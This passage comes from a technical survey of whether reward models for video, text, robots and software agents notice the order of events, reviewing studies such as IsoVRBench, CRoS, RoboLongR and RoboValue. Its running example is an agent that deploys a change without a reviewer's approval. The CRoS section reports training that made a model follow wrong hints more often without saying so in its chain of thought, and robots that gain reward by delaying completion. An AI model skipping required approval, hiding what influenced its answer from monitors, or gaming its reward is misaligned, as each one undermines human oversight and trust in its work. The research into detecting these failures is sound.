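The loss reaches zero only when the total reward of the preferred trajectory $\tau_p$ exceeds that of the rejected trajectory $\tau_n$ by at least a margin m. If the states recorded only the current event, the undiscounted sum of rewards would be the same for Monday and Tuesday, and the loss would stay at m. RLAF therefore gives the reward model the automaton's current state as an additional input, as reward machines do for the agent.

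Alinejad and colleagues tested RLAF in six simulated environments, including crafting tasks on grids and a warehouse robot that must fetch a scanner, scan a zone, return the scanner and deliver an item. They report that it matched or outperformed handwritten rewards and reward machines. However, the comparison somewhat favours RLAF. Its rankings use the distance to the next subgoal, which could explain some of its advantage, while the reward machine only gave 1 point for progress through the automaton and subtracted 0.1 per step.

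The method saves a designer from choosing a numerical reward for each subgoal, but it still requires an automaton that describes the correct order. The experiments used no human labels, so they don't show whether a model could learn such an order from human choices. They do suggest a practical approach in which the automaton tracks progress through the subgoals and people compare trajectories on everything it doesn't cover.

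### Reward models that read a complete text

Reward models for language models usually score a complete response at once, so they aren't restricted to summing a separate reward for each state. The network's representation of each word can depend on the words before it, so moving a sentence can change the score. In principle, such a model could fit any preference about order.

A reward model may learn little about the order of events from preference training. If few pairs differ only in order, learning its effect barely lowers the average loss. Learning the effects of correctness, tone or length may lower the loss much faster because they can affect many more pairs. Order can also correlate with other features. If agents that seek approval before deploying also write clearer reports, a reward model can predict most of the labels from clarity and give a high score to a clear report of an unapproved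 deployment. The model could still be accurate on ordinary comparisons, but testing it on trajectories with the events reordered could reveal the problem.

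## Reordering tests of video and text reward models

A reordering test changes only the order of the items in a sequence and checks whether the score changes. For example, we can compare a reward model's scores for the rising path and the falling path. If the scores are equal, the model ignores order for that pair. If they differ, the model is sensitive to order, although it may not prefer the order that people prefer.

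### Reading a sequence without using its order

A network that reads a complete sequence doesn't automatically use the order. Attention compares the contents of different positions, so developers have to add information about where each item is. Without that information, if every position attends to every other and the outputs are averaged, rearranging the inputs rearranges the outputs but doesn't change the average. Adding position information lets the model use order but doesn't guarantee that it will.

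Video models usually read only a few frames from each clip. If those frames are half a second apart, a sudden jump between two of them can look like fast movement. Some models also score each frame separately, as a per-state reward does.

### Shuffled clips in IsoVRBench

Developers train video generators, which produce clips from written prompts, with reward models fitted to people's choices between clips. In *IsoVRBench* (2026), Li, He and colleagues tested such reward models with pairs of clips designed to differ in one respect. They start with a generated clip, called the anchor, and make a second version that is worse in a known way, so nobody has to label the individual pairs. The benchmark has 1,000 pairs for each of eight changes. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which the best of nine reward models, and human raters, preferred the anchor:

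| Change | How the second clip differs | Best reward model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Shuffle | six segments in a different order | 60.8 | 100 |
| Frame Hold | 8 to 12 frames, each held until the next | 71.6 | 93 |
| Motion Re-gen | new motion between some of the original frames | 84.7 | 100 |
| Attribute Edit | one attribute of the prompt changed or removed | 78.9 | 98 |
| Reduced Steps | 8 rendering steps instead of 50 | 80.5 | 84 |
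| Aligned Weak Gen | weaker generator, same first frame | 76.3 | 98 |
| Weak Gen (5B) | weaker generator | 89.6 | 98 |
| Weakest Gen (1.3B) | weakest generator | 81.6 | 100 |

The last three changes can affect several qualities at once, but Temporal Shuffle is much more controlled. Li and colleagues cut each roughly five-second clip into six segments and rearranged them so that no segment stayed in its original place. They used the 1,000 clips with the most motion because rearranging a nearly still scene would make little visible difference. Raters judged 45 pairs of original and shuffled clips and preferred the original order every time.

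VideoReward, the most accurate reward model on this test, preferred the original order 60.8% of the time. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so VideoReward did clearly better than guessing but far worse than people. Six of the nine reward models scored at or below 50%. Two general-purpose models prompted to score the clips, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B, reached 58.9% and 57.1%, so the weakness isn't specific to models trained as reward models.

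The lowest scores don't show that the models favor shuffled video, because Li and colleagues counted ties as errors. A model called LiFT, which gives only ten distinct scores, tied on 61% of all pairs in the benchmark. It scored 11.9% on the reordering test, but when ties were left out, it scored the original order higher 43.0% of the time. Another model, VisionReward, rose from 27.7% to 47.4%. Counting ties as errors is still reasonable, because people can see the difference between the two orders and a model that ignores order would often tie.

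An order-blind model can also give the two versions of a clip different scores. PickScore scores frames separately and uses only 6 of the 81, and shuffling changes which frames it uses. That presumably explains why it rarely ties but still gets only 45.0% right. If it averaged its scores over all 81 frames, the two versions would always tie.

A model could do well on Temporal Shuffle by comparing neighbouring frames, as a transition reward does, without working out what should have come first. This is because rearranging the segments of a continuous shot creates up to five sudden jumps where they meet. Passing would not show that a model can recognise a late approval, since a recording of an agent that deploys first and gets approval afterwards has no such jumps. Failing is more informative, because a model that often misses such visible jumps is probably not very sensitive to order.

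### Why existing benchmarks did not reveal the problem

Li and colleagues compared the nine reward models' results on Temporal Shuffle with the models' results on five published benchmarks. The rank correlations were between −0.15 and +0.37, and none was statistically significant. With only nine models, a correlation would have to be about 0.7 to be significant, so these results don't rule out a moderate relationship.

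The results for individual models are more convincing. Two versions of UnifiedReward had the highest scores on two benchmarks, VideoGen-RewardBench and GenAI-Bench. Excluding ties, they preferred the original order in only 53.1% and 48.5% of shuffled pairs. VideoReward did best on shuffled clips but came last on a third benchmark, VBench-2.0.

One reason is that these benchmarks compare clips from different generators, some of which are much better than others. Li and colleagues predicted people's choices from the names of the two generators alone, and were right for 74% to 78% of the pairs on the three benchmarks, a higher accuracy than VideoReward's on any of them. A reward model can therefore do well by recognising the better generator, and training on people's choices in such data does little to teach it about order.

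### More frames and more training

To test whether models missed the shuffle because they read too few frames, Li and colleagues repeated the test with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 48 frames, up to the largest number each model could handle. Averaged over the nine reward models and the two general-purpose ones, going from four frames to the maximum raised accuracy on shuffled clips by only 1.5 percentage points. VideoReward improved far more, from near chance with four frames to 66.1% at its best, the highest score of any model tested. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B got worse, by 6.6 and 6.1 points. Reading too few frames explained part of VideoReward's low accuracy, but most of the gap between it and people remained.

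Training had a much larger effect. Li and colleagues built 160,000 more pairs, 20,000 for each of the same eight changes, and trained two reward models on them. One started from a general vision-language model with 2 billion parameters and reached 84.9% on Temporal Shuffle. The other started from VideoReward and reached 89.5%. Both have the same architecture as VideoReward, so VideoReward's lower score came from its training on people's choices, which had not taught it to use order as well as the architecture allows.

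The prompts in the test were new, but the changes were the same as in training. These results therefore show that a reward model can learn to spot this kind of shuffle, and leave open whether it learned anything more general about order. The other results are not very encouraging:

- On TemporalBench, which asks for the caption that correctly describes a video, the two new models scored 18.1% and 18.4%, below VideoReward's 21.3%.
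- On TempCompass, a similar test, they scored 66.9% and 69.7%, compared with 69.5% for VideoReward.
- Li and colleagues also used the reward models to train a video generator. Its score on VBench-2.0's measure of motion order was 19.9% before this training. It was 17.1% after training with VideoReward, and 17.7% and 13.8% after training with the new models.

The motion-order scores come from only 181 videos, so the differences could be due to chance. The new reward models did improve the generator in other ways. When people compared the three trained versions, they chose the two trained with the new models 55.4% and 51.2% of the time, and the one trained with VideoReward 43.3% of the time. These results are a good reason to use such pairs in training, but they aren't evidence that the generator got better at ordering events correctly.

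### When shuffled frames still contain the answer

Another reordering test is to ask a model questions about a video and see whether shuffling the frames makes its answers worse. In *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?*, Sadhu and Cooper (2026) did this with four open models. They gave each model the frames in order, the same frames shuffled, or no frames.

Their main test set comes from CLEVRER, a collection of computer-generated scenes in which objects collide. The questions are counterfactual, and each one has a single correct option. There are 105 of them, from 86 videos. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-VL-8B before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to CLEVRER questions:

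| | Frames in order | Frames shuffled | No frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.1 | 40.0 | 17.1 |
| After training | 41.9 | 42.9 | 27.6 |

Accuracy with ordered frames rose by 4.8 points, while accuracy without any frames rose by 10.5. At least some of what the model learned was therefore unrelated to the videos. It may have learned which answers were likely or how to format them. Showing the frames in the correct order gave no advantage before or after training.

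Sadhu and Cooper made 41 such comparisons between ordered and shuffled frames, covering different models, training methods and test sets. In 38 of them, the 95% interval for the advantage of the correct order included zero. The clearest exception was a 4-billion-parameter model that, after training, scored 12.4 points higher on CLEVRER with ordered frames than with shuffled ones. Even if order never mattered, about two of the 41 intervals would be expected to exclude zero by chance. The intervals are typically about 10 points wide, so the study could easily have missed an advantage of a few points.

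One of the training methods taught order directly by rewarding models for putting shuffled groups of frames back in sequence, telling forward from backward playback and picking the next frame. After this training, the 8-billion-parameter model answered 45 of the 105 questions correctly with ordered frames and 42 with shuffled ones, a gap too small to mean much. Li and colleagues' models got better at recognising shuffled clips because they were trained and tested on that task. A model that can reconstruct an order won't necessarily use it for another purpose.

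Equal accuracy on ordered and shuffled frames doesn't prove that a model ignores order, either. The question may not depend on order, or the model may be able to work out the order from the frames. If one frame shows a ball approaching a cube and another shows the cube lying several inches away, the approach almost certainly came first. Sadhu and Cooper did not check each question for such clues. They suggest a better test, in which both orders are plausible and the correct answer depends on which one the model sees. The deploying agent's two runs would be suitable if each moment showed only the current event.

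### A study of solutions that did not reorder the steps

For text, the title of *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) suggests a test of whether reward models follow the order of an argument. The study examined models that score written solutions to mathematics problems, and changed their input in six ways:

- removing the question
- replacing the numbers in the question with random ones
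- pairing solutions with the wrong questions
- removing the first half of the solution's steps
- removing the second half
- removing every step and leaving only the final answer

Xu and colleagues call the third change "question shuffling", but it keeps the steps of each solution in their original order. None of the six changes is a reordering test.

Xu and colleagues measured the effect partly by having a reward model choose the best of several solutions. In one experiment, a small Llama model solved 24.8% of the problems on average without a reward model. When the reward model chose from eight solutions, this rose to 35.2%. The result was 32.2% when the reward model wasn't given the question and 24.0% when it was given the wrong one. They conclude that reward models' scores depend more on whether the text is consistent than on whether the solution follows from the question.

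A wrong question removed the whole benefit of the reward model. The claim that the question itself matters little is less secure. Hiding the question removed 3.0 of the 10.4 points gained in this experiment, as much as removing the first half of every solution did. With stronger mathematics models, hiding the question lowered the result by only 0.4 points when choosing among 16 solutions, but the reward model had raised the result by only 2.1 points there.

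None of this shows whether the reward models use the order of the steps. A model that only compared the numbers in a solution with those in the question and counted the steps would react to wrong questions, changed numbers and missing steps, yet give the same score to the same steps in any order. The missing experiment would be easy to run. It would move a conclusion ahead of its support, as in the earlier "so 2x = 6" example, and compare the scores. Some steps can safely go in any order, so someone would also have to mark which rearrangements break the argument.

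### Using scrambled reasoning as a reward

*CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scrambles the steps of a chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer, and uses the result as a reward. The name stands for "Causality Reward on Scrambled CoTs". A model can write a convincing chain of thought that plays no part in producing the answer, so the method is designed to reward chains that the answer depends on.

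Let s be the chain of thought for a response r, and let $\tilde s^{(1)},\dots,\tilde s^{(M)}$ be M scrambled versions of it. The score is

$$F(r)=\ell(s)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell\big(\tilde s^{(j)}\big)$$

Here ℓ is the average log-probability of the tokens in the original answer, given the question and a version of the chain. A copy of the language model, frozen before training, calculates it. Suppose the answer is one token long and has probability 0.8 after the original chain, and 0.4 and 0.2 after two scrambled ones. Then F = ln 0.8 − (ln 0.4 + ln 0.2)/2, or about 1.04. If scrambling doesn't change the answer's probability, F is 0.

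Yu and colleagues count each non-empty line as a step and use two scrambled versions of every chain with at least four steps. They accept a permutation if it disturbs the order enough, which they define as a Kendall's τ of at most 0.3. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of steps still in their original order minus the share now reversed, so a five-step chain must have at least four of its ten pairs reversed.

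The reward still comes mainly from correct answers, which earn 1 point. Among the correct responses to a question, the one with the highest F earns an extra 0.3 points and the one with the lowest loses 0.3, with the others evenly spaced between them. Wrong answers get nothing from CRoS, so a model isn't rewarded for a fragile chain that leads to the wrong result. Using raw values of F instead of ranks, with a larger weight on them, gave lower accuracy than rewarding correct answers alone.

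Yu and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B on one logic task and one number puzzle, then tested it on 100 problems from each of five other kinds of logic problems and games. It got 46.8% right with CRoS, compared with 41.8% when they rewarded only correct answers and 43.8% with the best rival method. When they used 500 problems of each kind, the lead over rewarding only correct answers shrank from 5.0 to 1.3 points (44.9% against 43.6%). Averaged over five levels of difficulty in this larger test, the lead was 1.7 points. In a separate experiment with a 12-billion-parameter model, the lead was 3.0 points, also averaged over difficulty levels. CRoS probably does help, but by less than the 5.0 points in the first test.

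Keeping the content of the steps also avoided the much shorter chains that two other methods produced. Those methods delete parts of the chain and reward the model if its answer then changes, and their chains averaged 350 and 316 tokens. Chains averaged 1,762 tokens with CRoS, close to the 1,890 for a model rewarded only for correct answers.

### Whether hints and scrambling reveal what an answer depends on

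The other main result comes from a test in which Yu and colleagues added a wrong answer to each question as a hint, for example in a remark by the user. They looked at cases where the model answered correctly without the hint but switched to the wrong answer with it. After training with CRoS, the model acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought in 34.0% of these cases, compared with 20.2% for the original model and 18.8% for the model rewarded only for correct answers. Another language model judged whether a response acknowledged the hint. Under a stricter rule that searched for explicit mentions, the figures were 26.0%, 12.1% and 13.3%, respectively.

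However, the model trained with CRoS also followed wrong hints more often. Its average rate of what Yu and colleagues call sycophancy was 21.8%, compared with 10.6% for the original model. Multiplying these rates by the share of cases without an acknowledgement suggests that the model followed a hint silently roughly 14% of the time with CRoS and 8% originally. These estimates are rough because they combine averages over different types of hint. Still, someone who relies on the chain of thought to catch outside influence could miss more cases after this training, even though a larger share of them is visible. The model also refused unanswerable questions less often. Yu and colleagues think both changes may be natural consequences of relying more on the chain of thought.

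It is doubtful that F measures such reliance, because an answer can depend on a set of steps without depending on their order. Suppose a model adds up four prices. One chain lists the prices as 5, 7, 8 and 6 and then writes "the bill is 26". Another keeps a running total: "the total is 5", "the total is 12", "the total is 20", "the total is 26". Scrambling the first chain should make little difference to the answer, because only one line states a total. Scrambling the second can leave "the total is 12" at the end and make 26 much less likely. CRoS would then favour the second chain, although the answer depends just as much on the reasoning in the first.

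The position of the answer could have a similar effect. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models worked solutions to school mathematics problems and corrupted some of the steps. For a model with 3 billion parameters, errors in the last third of a solution reduced accuracy by 76 points if the solution ended by stating the answer, but by 4 points if that statement was removed. The model was mostly copying the stated answer. The effect was close to zero for a model with 32 billion parameters. Garcia changed the content of steps instead of their order, but scrambling also moves the line that states the answer. Garcia also found strong effects in a model the same size as the one used in the main CRoS experiments.

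Yu and colleagues tested for this by inserting a sentence that gives away the answer at different points in the chain. Their score, CRoS, ranged from 0.07 to 0.12 depending on the position. Two older measures ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 and from 0.36 to 0.54, so Yu and colleagues describe CRoS as more stable. But the three measures use different scales. The highest CRoS score was 1.7 times the lowest, compared with 2.7 times and 1.5 times for the older measures, so in relative terms CRoS was no more stable than the second of these.

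Because the frozen model calculates F, the score measures how much the order matters to the model before training. The trained model may use its chains differently. The accuracy results make CRoS interesting as a training method whatever F measures, but a high F alone isn't good evidence that the answer came from the reasoning.

### Order checks in agent benchmarks

For software agents, the required order is often known in advance, so a benchmark can check it directly. τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, still scores the final database and what the agent finally tells the customer. *PolicyGuide* (2026), which presents a system for guiding agents through company procedures, adds a check of the intermediate steps in τ²-bench's telecom tasks. It checks, for example, that the agent diagnoses a problem before trying to fix it, gets consent, and applies corrections in the right order.

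Across 160 runs, the agent guided by PolicyGuide reached the correct outcome and passed every relevant check 56.2% of the time. The rate was 17.5% for ReAct, a standard method in which an agent alternates between reasoning and acting, and 13.1% for a rival system called PolicyGuard. A run could fail because of a wrong outcome, a missing step or a misplaced step, so these rates don't show how often order alone caused a failure. PolicyGuide's developers also wrote the checks, although two of them first drew up the requirements independently.

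*Gaia2* (2026) presents a benchmark that scores agents partly on the order of their actions. It describes each task as a graph in which some actions depend on others, and an agent passes only if it performs every required action, each after the actions it depends on. *ARE* (2025), which describes the benchmark's software, gives the example of two actions, A and B, that both depend on C. The agent may do C-A-B or C-B-A, but the other four orders fail. On 450 labelled trajectories, this automatic check agreed with the labels 98% of the time.

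For the deploying agent, such a graph would accept Monday's run and reject Tuesday's. It also avoids requiring one exact sequence when several would do. *MobilePA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that plan tasks on a phone, avoids this too. It compares the order of the agent's calls for tasks with only one correct sequence, and the change in the database for tasks where several sequences can lead to the right result. That works if all the alternatives are acceptable, but it would miss a forbidden order that produces the same database.

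Gaia2's check has its own gap because it ignores actions that only read information. This lets agents explore freely, but an agent that deploys a change without checking for the reviewer's approval isn't penalized if the approval exists. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tests whether an agent has established the relevant facts before it takes a consequential action. It also requires those facts to concern the right item in the right state. An agent therefore fails if it looks up the approval for last week's change and then deploys today's, even though it did the steps in the right order.

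## Robot rewards that depend on completed earlier stages

Unlike a software agent's log, a robot's camera image may not show what happened earlier. Suppose a robot has to store an object by opening a drawer, placing the object inside and closing the drawer. If it opens and closes the drawer without putting the object in, the last image can look much like the end of a successful run. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) use this example in *RoboLongR* to argue that a reward for progress should depend on whether the earlier stages are complete.

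The last image shows the mistake if the object is still on the table in view of the camera, but if the object has rolled out of view, only the history shows it. A state that consists of only the current image is then missing necessary information, as the deploying agent's state is when it leaves out the approval.

### Learning progress from successful demonstrations

Developers often train robot reward models on recordings of successful runs and label each frame with the fraction of the recording that has passed. A frame three seconds into a ten-second recording is labeled 0.3. The model learns to predict this label from the images and the instruction, so nobody has to decide how much each action is worth.

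These recordings almost never show the robot attempting a stage before completing its prerequisite. Whenever it closes the drawer at the end of a successful demonstration, the object is already inside. The closing motion therefore predicts a high label as well as the object's presence in the drawer does, so training doesn't penalize a model for relying on the motion alone.

ReWiND, a robot reward model from 2025, adds artificial failures to its training data by playing part of a demonstration forward and then backward, so that the robot seems to undo its work. It also marks the position of only the first frame, so the model can't infer progress from the frame number, as Liang, Lin and colleagues explain in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026). The model learns from the rewound videos that progress can fall. But these videos never skip a stage on the way forward, so they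 don't show what a later stage looks like without an earlier one.

### Swapping segments of a demonstration

RoboLongR creates such examples by rearranging demonstrations. It cuts a recording into segments, picks three in a row and swaps the second and third, so that "open, place, close" becomes "open, close, place". The frames within each segment stay in their original order.

The swapped recording also needs new labels. If $y_t$ is the original label at step t and $t_*$ is the first displaced step, the new label is

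$$\tilde y_t=\begin{cases}y_t & t<t_*\\ 0 & t\ge t_*\end{cases}$$

RoboLongR starts with a label equal to the square of the fraction of the trajectory that has elapsed. If the three drawer stages take equal time, the labels at their ends are 1/9, 4/9 and 1. In the swapped version, the label rises to 1/9 while the drawer opens, then drops to 0 when the closing segment begins too early. It stays at 0 while the object is placed, because that stage now comes after the mistake.

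Chen and colleagues trained the model on 1,760 demonstrations of 88 simulated tasks and 4,000 recordings of real robots. They made swapped copies of the simulated demonstrations about half the time. They sometimes rewound the real recordings but did not swap them. For the first round of training, they cut the simulated demonstrations into equal parts. For the second, they moved the cuts to places where the first model's predicted progress sharply sped up or slowed down, and used that model's rescaled predictions as the new labels. These segments need not match what a person would call a stage. Many of the 88 tasks are single actions, such as opening a door, so a swap may only exchange two parts of one movement.

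A swapped recording also differs from a real mistake. Because the closing segment was filmed after the object had gone in, the swapped video shows the drawer closing with the object inside, then cuts suddenly to an open drawer without it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such cuts can serve as cues. As with reordered video clips, a model could learn to detect the cut instead of the missing prerequisite.

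### Remembering stages and correcting mistakes

The reward model also has to retain information about earlier stages. RoboLongR's transformer can draw directly on 100 frames, but an episode in simulation can last 500 steps, so a recurrent memory carries a summary of older frames forward. Training doesn't use errors on one block of frames to correct how the model processed the previous block, so the memory isn't directly trained to keep information that will matter only much later.

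To learn a new task, the robot first imitates 20 demonstrations and then practises by reinforcement learning, with the current progress score as its reward at every step. The robot can therefore earn more by delaying completion than by finishing quickly, an incentive that Chen and colleagues acknowledge. With their discount factor of 0.99, an unfinished run that scores 0.8 for 500 steps earns about 79 points. A run that succeeds after 100 steps and then ends earns only about 63 points even if every step scores 1.

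They partly counter it, and other errors in the reward, by looking for failed episodes that scored well. If three consecutive episodes of a task fail and each scores above 0.65 at some point, the reward model takes one training step that pushes its scores for all three towards 0. The method needs only a success or failure label for each episode, but that label doesn't show where the mistake happened. If the robot opened the drawer correctly and then closed it empty, the correction also lowers the score for opening it.

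### Testing the model on swapped demonstrations

Chen and colleagues ran a reordering test on 180 demonstrations, ten from each of 18 tasks that the reward model had not been trained on. They swapped intact segments, compared the average score over all frames before and after the swap, and counted ties as errors. As controls, they rewound demonstrations and spliced in the same stage from another successful run. Splicing adds cuts without changing the order.

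| | RoboLongR | ReWiND |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the original order scored higher | 90.0% | 55.0% |
| Average lead over the swapped version | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Average lead over the rewound version | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Average lead over the spliced version | 0.05 | 0.03 |

ReWiND recognised rewound videos almost as well as RoboLongR did, but its 55.0% on swapped ones is within the range expected from guessing. Training on videos of progress running backward evidently did not enable it to detect stages in the wrong order.

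RoboLongR's small lead over the spliced version suggests that it doesn't penalise every cut. But this control is imperfect, because the spliced segments have to fit the stages around them and so should join more smoothly than swapped ones, and because RoboLongR had trained on similar splices labelled as normal progress. It had also trained on some of the types of swap used in the test. Chen and colleagues had retrained ReWiND on the same recordings, but with ReWiND's own method, which involves no swaps. The result is good evidence that a model can learn to detect swapped segments in unfamiliar tasks, but weaker evidence that it understands prerequisites.

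Chen and colleagues tested this more directly on four tasks with a real robot arm, plotting the scores for failed runs in which the robot had missed a prerequisite. ReWiND gave substantial rewards to failed and valid runs alike. RoboLongR clearly separated the two on three tasks, including the drawer. On the fourth, wiping a board, its score rose towards the end of the failed run as the scene came to resemble a clean board, but it stayed below the score for a valid run. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often RoboLongR would detect such failures.

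### Effects on what the robots learn

On the 18 simulated tasks, robots trained with RoboLongR succeeded 31.8% of the time on average, compared with 22.6% for ReWiND, the next-best method, and 7.8% for imitation alone. Without swapped segments, RoboLongR's average fell to 24.3%, which erased most of its lead over ReWiND and was the largest drop from removing any component. The average fell to 28.9% without the recurrent memory and to 28.4% without the correction of high-scoring failures.

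Chen and colleagues also trained a version of the network to identify the current stage and penalised it whenever its estimate moved back to an earlier stage. Robots trained with this version succeeded 20.1% of the time, so recognising stages was not enough by itself.

RoboLongR's gain over ReWiND was larger on tasks with strong physical prerequisites. It averaged 37.8% on nine such tasks, compared with 23.6% for ReWiND. On nine tasks with a more flexible order, the averages were 25.9% and 21.6%. RoboLongR's sensitivity to order would explain this pattern, but the two groups of tasks also require different kinds of manipulation.

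With the real arm, RoboLongR succeeded in 23 of 40 trials and ReWiND in 10 of 40. On the drawer task, RoboLongR succeeded in 7 of 10 trials and ReWiND in 2 of 10.

### One required order or several valid ones

The drawer task allows only one order. A robot putting a pair of shoes in a box has to open the lid first but can then start with either shoe. A robot setting a table can place the items in any order. If a robot builds a pyramid with layers of three, two and one blocks and finishes each layer before starting the next, 3! × 2! × 1! = 12 of the 720 possible orders are valid.

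A demonstration shows only one of the valid orders, and RoboLongR's swaps treat the others as mistakes. If a demonstration places a plate, then a fork, then a glass, the swapped version places the plate, then the glass, then the fork, and every frame from the glass onward gets a reward target of 0. Chen and colleagues state that these zero targets can penalise valid orders, as well as runs in which the robot recovers from an error.

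The reordering test probably has the same problem. Half of the 180 demonstrations come from the nine flexible tasks, eight of which allow any order. RoboLongR scored the original higher than the reordered version in 162 pairs. Even if those include all 90 pairs from the stricter tasks, at least 72 must come from the flexible ones. Some of those swaps may have broken up a single placement, which would be wrong in any task. But others may have produced an acceptable order, and the test still counted a lower score for it as correct.

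RoboLongR still did better than ReWiND on all 18 tasks, so a bias against valid orders did not cancel its advantages. A robot that can finish a task in one way loses little if its reward model gives lower rewards to the others. The bias would matter more if an obstacle ruled out the demonstrated order, or if a developer used the model to compare robots that work in different orders. Avoiding the bias requires information about which stages depend on which. A reward machine can store this information, but a single demonstration doesn't provide it.

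### Credit for the same subtask in different orders

Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *RoboValue*, test robot reward models on 35 tasks, some with recordings of several valid orders. For each subtask, they measure how much the score rises between its start and its end, and compare the rises across orders. Let G be the typical size of a subtask's median rise, and D the typical deviation from that median, both calculated as root mean squares. The consistency score is

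$$\frac{G-D}{G+D}$$

Suppose placing a cup raises the score by 0.4 in one order and 0.2 in the other. The median is 0.3 and the deviation is 0.1, so the consistency for this subtask alone is 0.5. If the rises were 0.6 and 0, the consistency would be 0.

In a task that involves arranging a tea set, the 8-billion-parameter preview of Robo-Dopamine 2.0 had a consistency of −0.41, which means that the deviations were about 2.4 times as large as the typical rise. This model compares pairs of states with the help of a reference demonstration. It gave much more credit for placing the cup when the robot did so last instead of first, and less credit for placing a canister when that came first instead of last. Robometer, which learned from comparisons between trajectories as well as from progress labels, had a consistency of 0.02. Both models were more consistent when the robot filled a pen holder,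 where the subtasks are all similar placements.

Progress labels can produce this inequality by themselves. RoboLongR starts from squared labels, which, for three stages of equal length, rise by 1/9 during the first stage and 5/9 during the last. A model that fitted demonstrations in both orders perfectly would give the same stage five times as much credit when it comes last as when it comes first.

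Unequal credit isn't always a mistake, and Liu and colleagues note that matching subtasks need not contribute equally. The rises in progress add up to the final value minus the initial one, so two orders can also have the same total despite unequal rises. The inequality matters if a developer uses the rises to select or weight segments for training, because the robot would then practise a subtask more or less depending on where it occurred in the trajectory.

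### Why agreement with elapsed time is a weak test

Developers often evaluate these models by value-order correlation, the rank correlation between a model's scores and the times of the frames in a successful recording. It equals 1 if every frame scores higher than the one before. But time and progress increase together in such recordings, so a score based only on elapsed time does as well as one based on progress in the task.

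Liang and colleagues included a control that reads only the elapsed time. Its value-order correlation was 1.000, higher than that of any reward model they tested, but it never detected a loss of progress. They tested for such losses on 1,117 videos of real robots, in which they had marked when each part of a task was completed or undone. The 4-billion-parameter version of RoboReward had a correlation of 0.81 on successful runs but detected only 4.4% of the losses of progress, because it grades completion on a five-point scale that is too coarse to register most changes.

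RoboReward's final scores nevertheless identified completed runs well. A model that would be a poor choice for rewarding every step might therefore be good enough for a developer who only wants to filter recordings.

In one group of videos, the robot breaks a condition of the task. These runs look like progress because the robot may grasp, carry and release an object without trouble and still have done the wrong thing. Most of the models predicted the direction of progress less well on this group than a control that always predicts a rise. Some of the runs skip a prerequisite, but others involve wrong objects, wrong destinations or omitted items, so the group doesn't isolate the effect of order.

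### Reversed playback and recurring states

RoboValue includes two tests that help distinguish models that track task progress from those that track only elapsed time. In the first, the model watches a successful recording forward and then backward as one continuous video. Its score should rise in the first half and fall in the second, and the result is the average of the two halves' correlations with the expected direction. A model that tracks only elapsed time gets 1 for the first half and −1 for the second, which averages to 0.

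The other test uses long recordings in which the robot returns to positions that look alike after completing different amounts of work. An image of an empty gripper above the table could come from before the first placement or after the third, so scoring it correctly requires the history. Liu and colleagues again correlate the scores with time, so a model that outputs only the elapsed time would get a perfect result. A high result is informative only if the model also does well on reversed playback.

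| Model | Forward only | Forward, then backward | Recurring states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock alone (by definition) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| TOPReward-32B | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| RynnValue-4B | 0.73 | 0.82 | −0.24 |
| Flora | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

TOPReward's score is the probability that a general vision-language model assigns to the task being complete. Its results look much like the clock's. If its correlation in the forward half was about the same as on ordinary recordings, its correlation in the backward half must have been about −0.4. That would mean the score tended to keep rising while the robot appeared to undo its work, even though Liu and colleagues had removed written timestamps from the videos.

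Robometer and RynnValue, which predicts the time left until completion, have the opposite weakness. Both were trained on altered time sequences and respond well to reversal, but they fail to account for completed work when similar images recur. Their inputs include earlier frames, so they had access to at least part of the history. They would be poor choices for the drawer task if the object was out of sight.

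Flora, which learned to grade partial outcomes, and the general-purpose model GPT-6.1 Sol did well on both tests. Liu and colleagues told GPT-6.1 Sol to keep credit for completed work and withdraw it if the robot undid that work, so part of its success may come from the prompt. Neither test includes stages done in the wrong order, so a good result doesn't show that a model would detect a missing prerequisite.

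### Learning from real setbacks

Reversed playback is also an unusual kind of failure. As Liang and colleagues point out, a robot that drops an object loses progress while the video runs forward, and the camera records a falling object, not a grasp in reverse. Models trained on artificial failures may therefore miss real ones. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared the rankings of three reward models, including ReWiND, with those of people who had watched real robots. The models' rankings matched people's on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but on only 52% to 62% for using tools. Guessing would give 50%. Tian and colleagues attribute the poor results on tool use to a shortage of recorded failures, although tool use is also harder to judge for other reasons.

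Real failures are hard to label with numbers. If a cup slips from the gripper and lands back on the table, nobody can say whether progress is now 0.2 or 0.3, but it is clearly lower than just before the cup fell. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model on such comparisons between moments of the same run, together with time labels from successful runs.

On four simulated tasks, the robots' average success over the course of training was 19.6% with time labels alone and 36.7% with comparisons within runs added. When the same extra recordings were used to add preferences between whole runs instead, it was 19.4%. A preference between two runs doesn't indicate which moment made one of them worse, and a robot that learns from step-by-step rewards needs that information. A model that continued its training on the comparisons within runs, without time labels, ordered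 the moments best, but its scores varied by only about 0.002 within a run, too little to guide a robot.

Labels of this kind could avoid RoboLongR's bias against valid orders, because an annotator marks a loss only where one occurred. A robot that places the glass before the fork, for example, would get no penalty. The drawer case is harder because Event2Reward receives the first frame, a short stretch of recent frames and sometimes an image of the goal. If the robot should have stored the object before that stretch began, the input may not show whether it did.

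## What order-sensitivity costs in data, computation and reliability

A reward model that can respond to order has more to learn than one that can't. How much more depends mainly on how many orders it can score independently.

### How many numbers a score needs

Suppose a task has ten stages and each happens once. They can come in 10! = 3,628,800 orders. The table gives the number of parameters that different kinds of score need:

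| Score | 10 stages | 20 stages |
|---|---|---|
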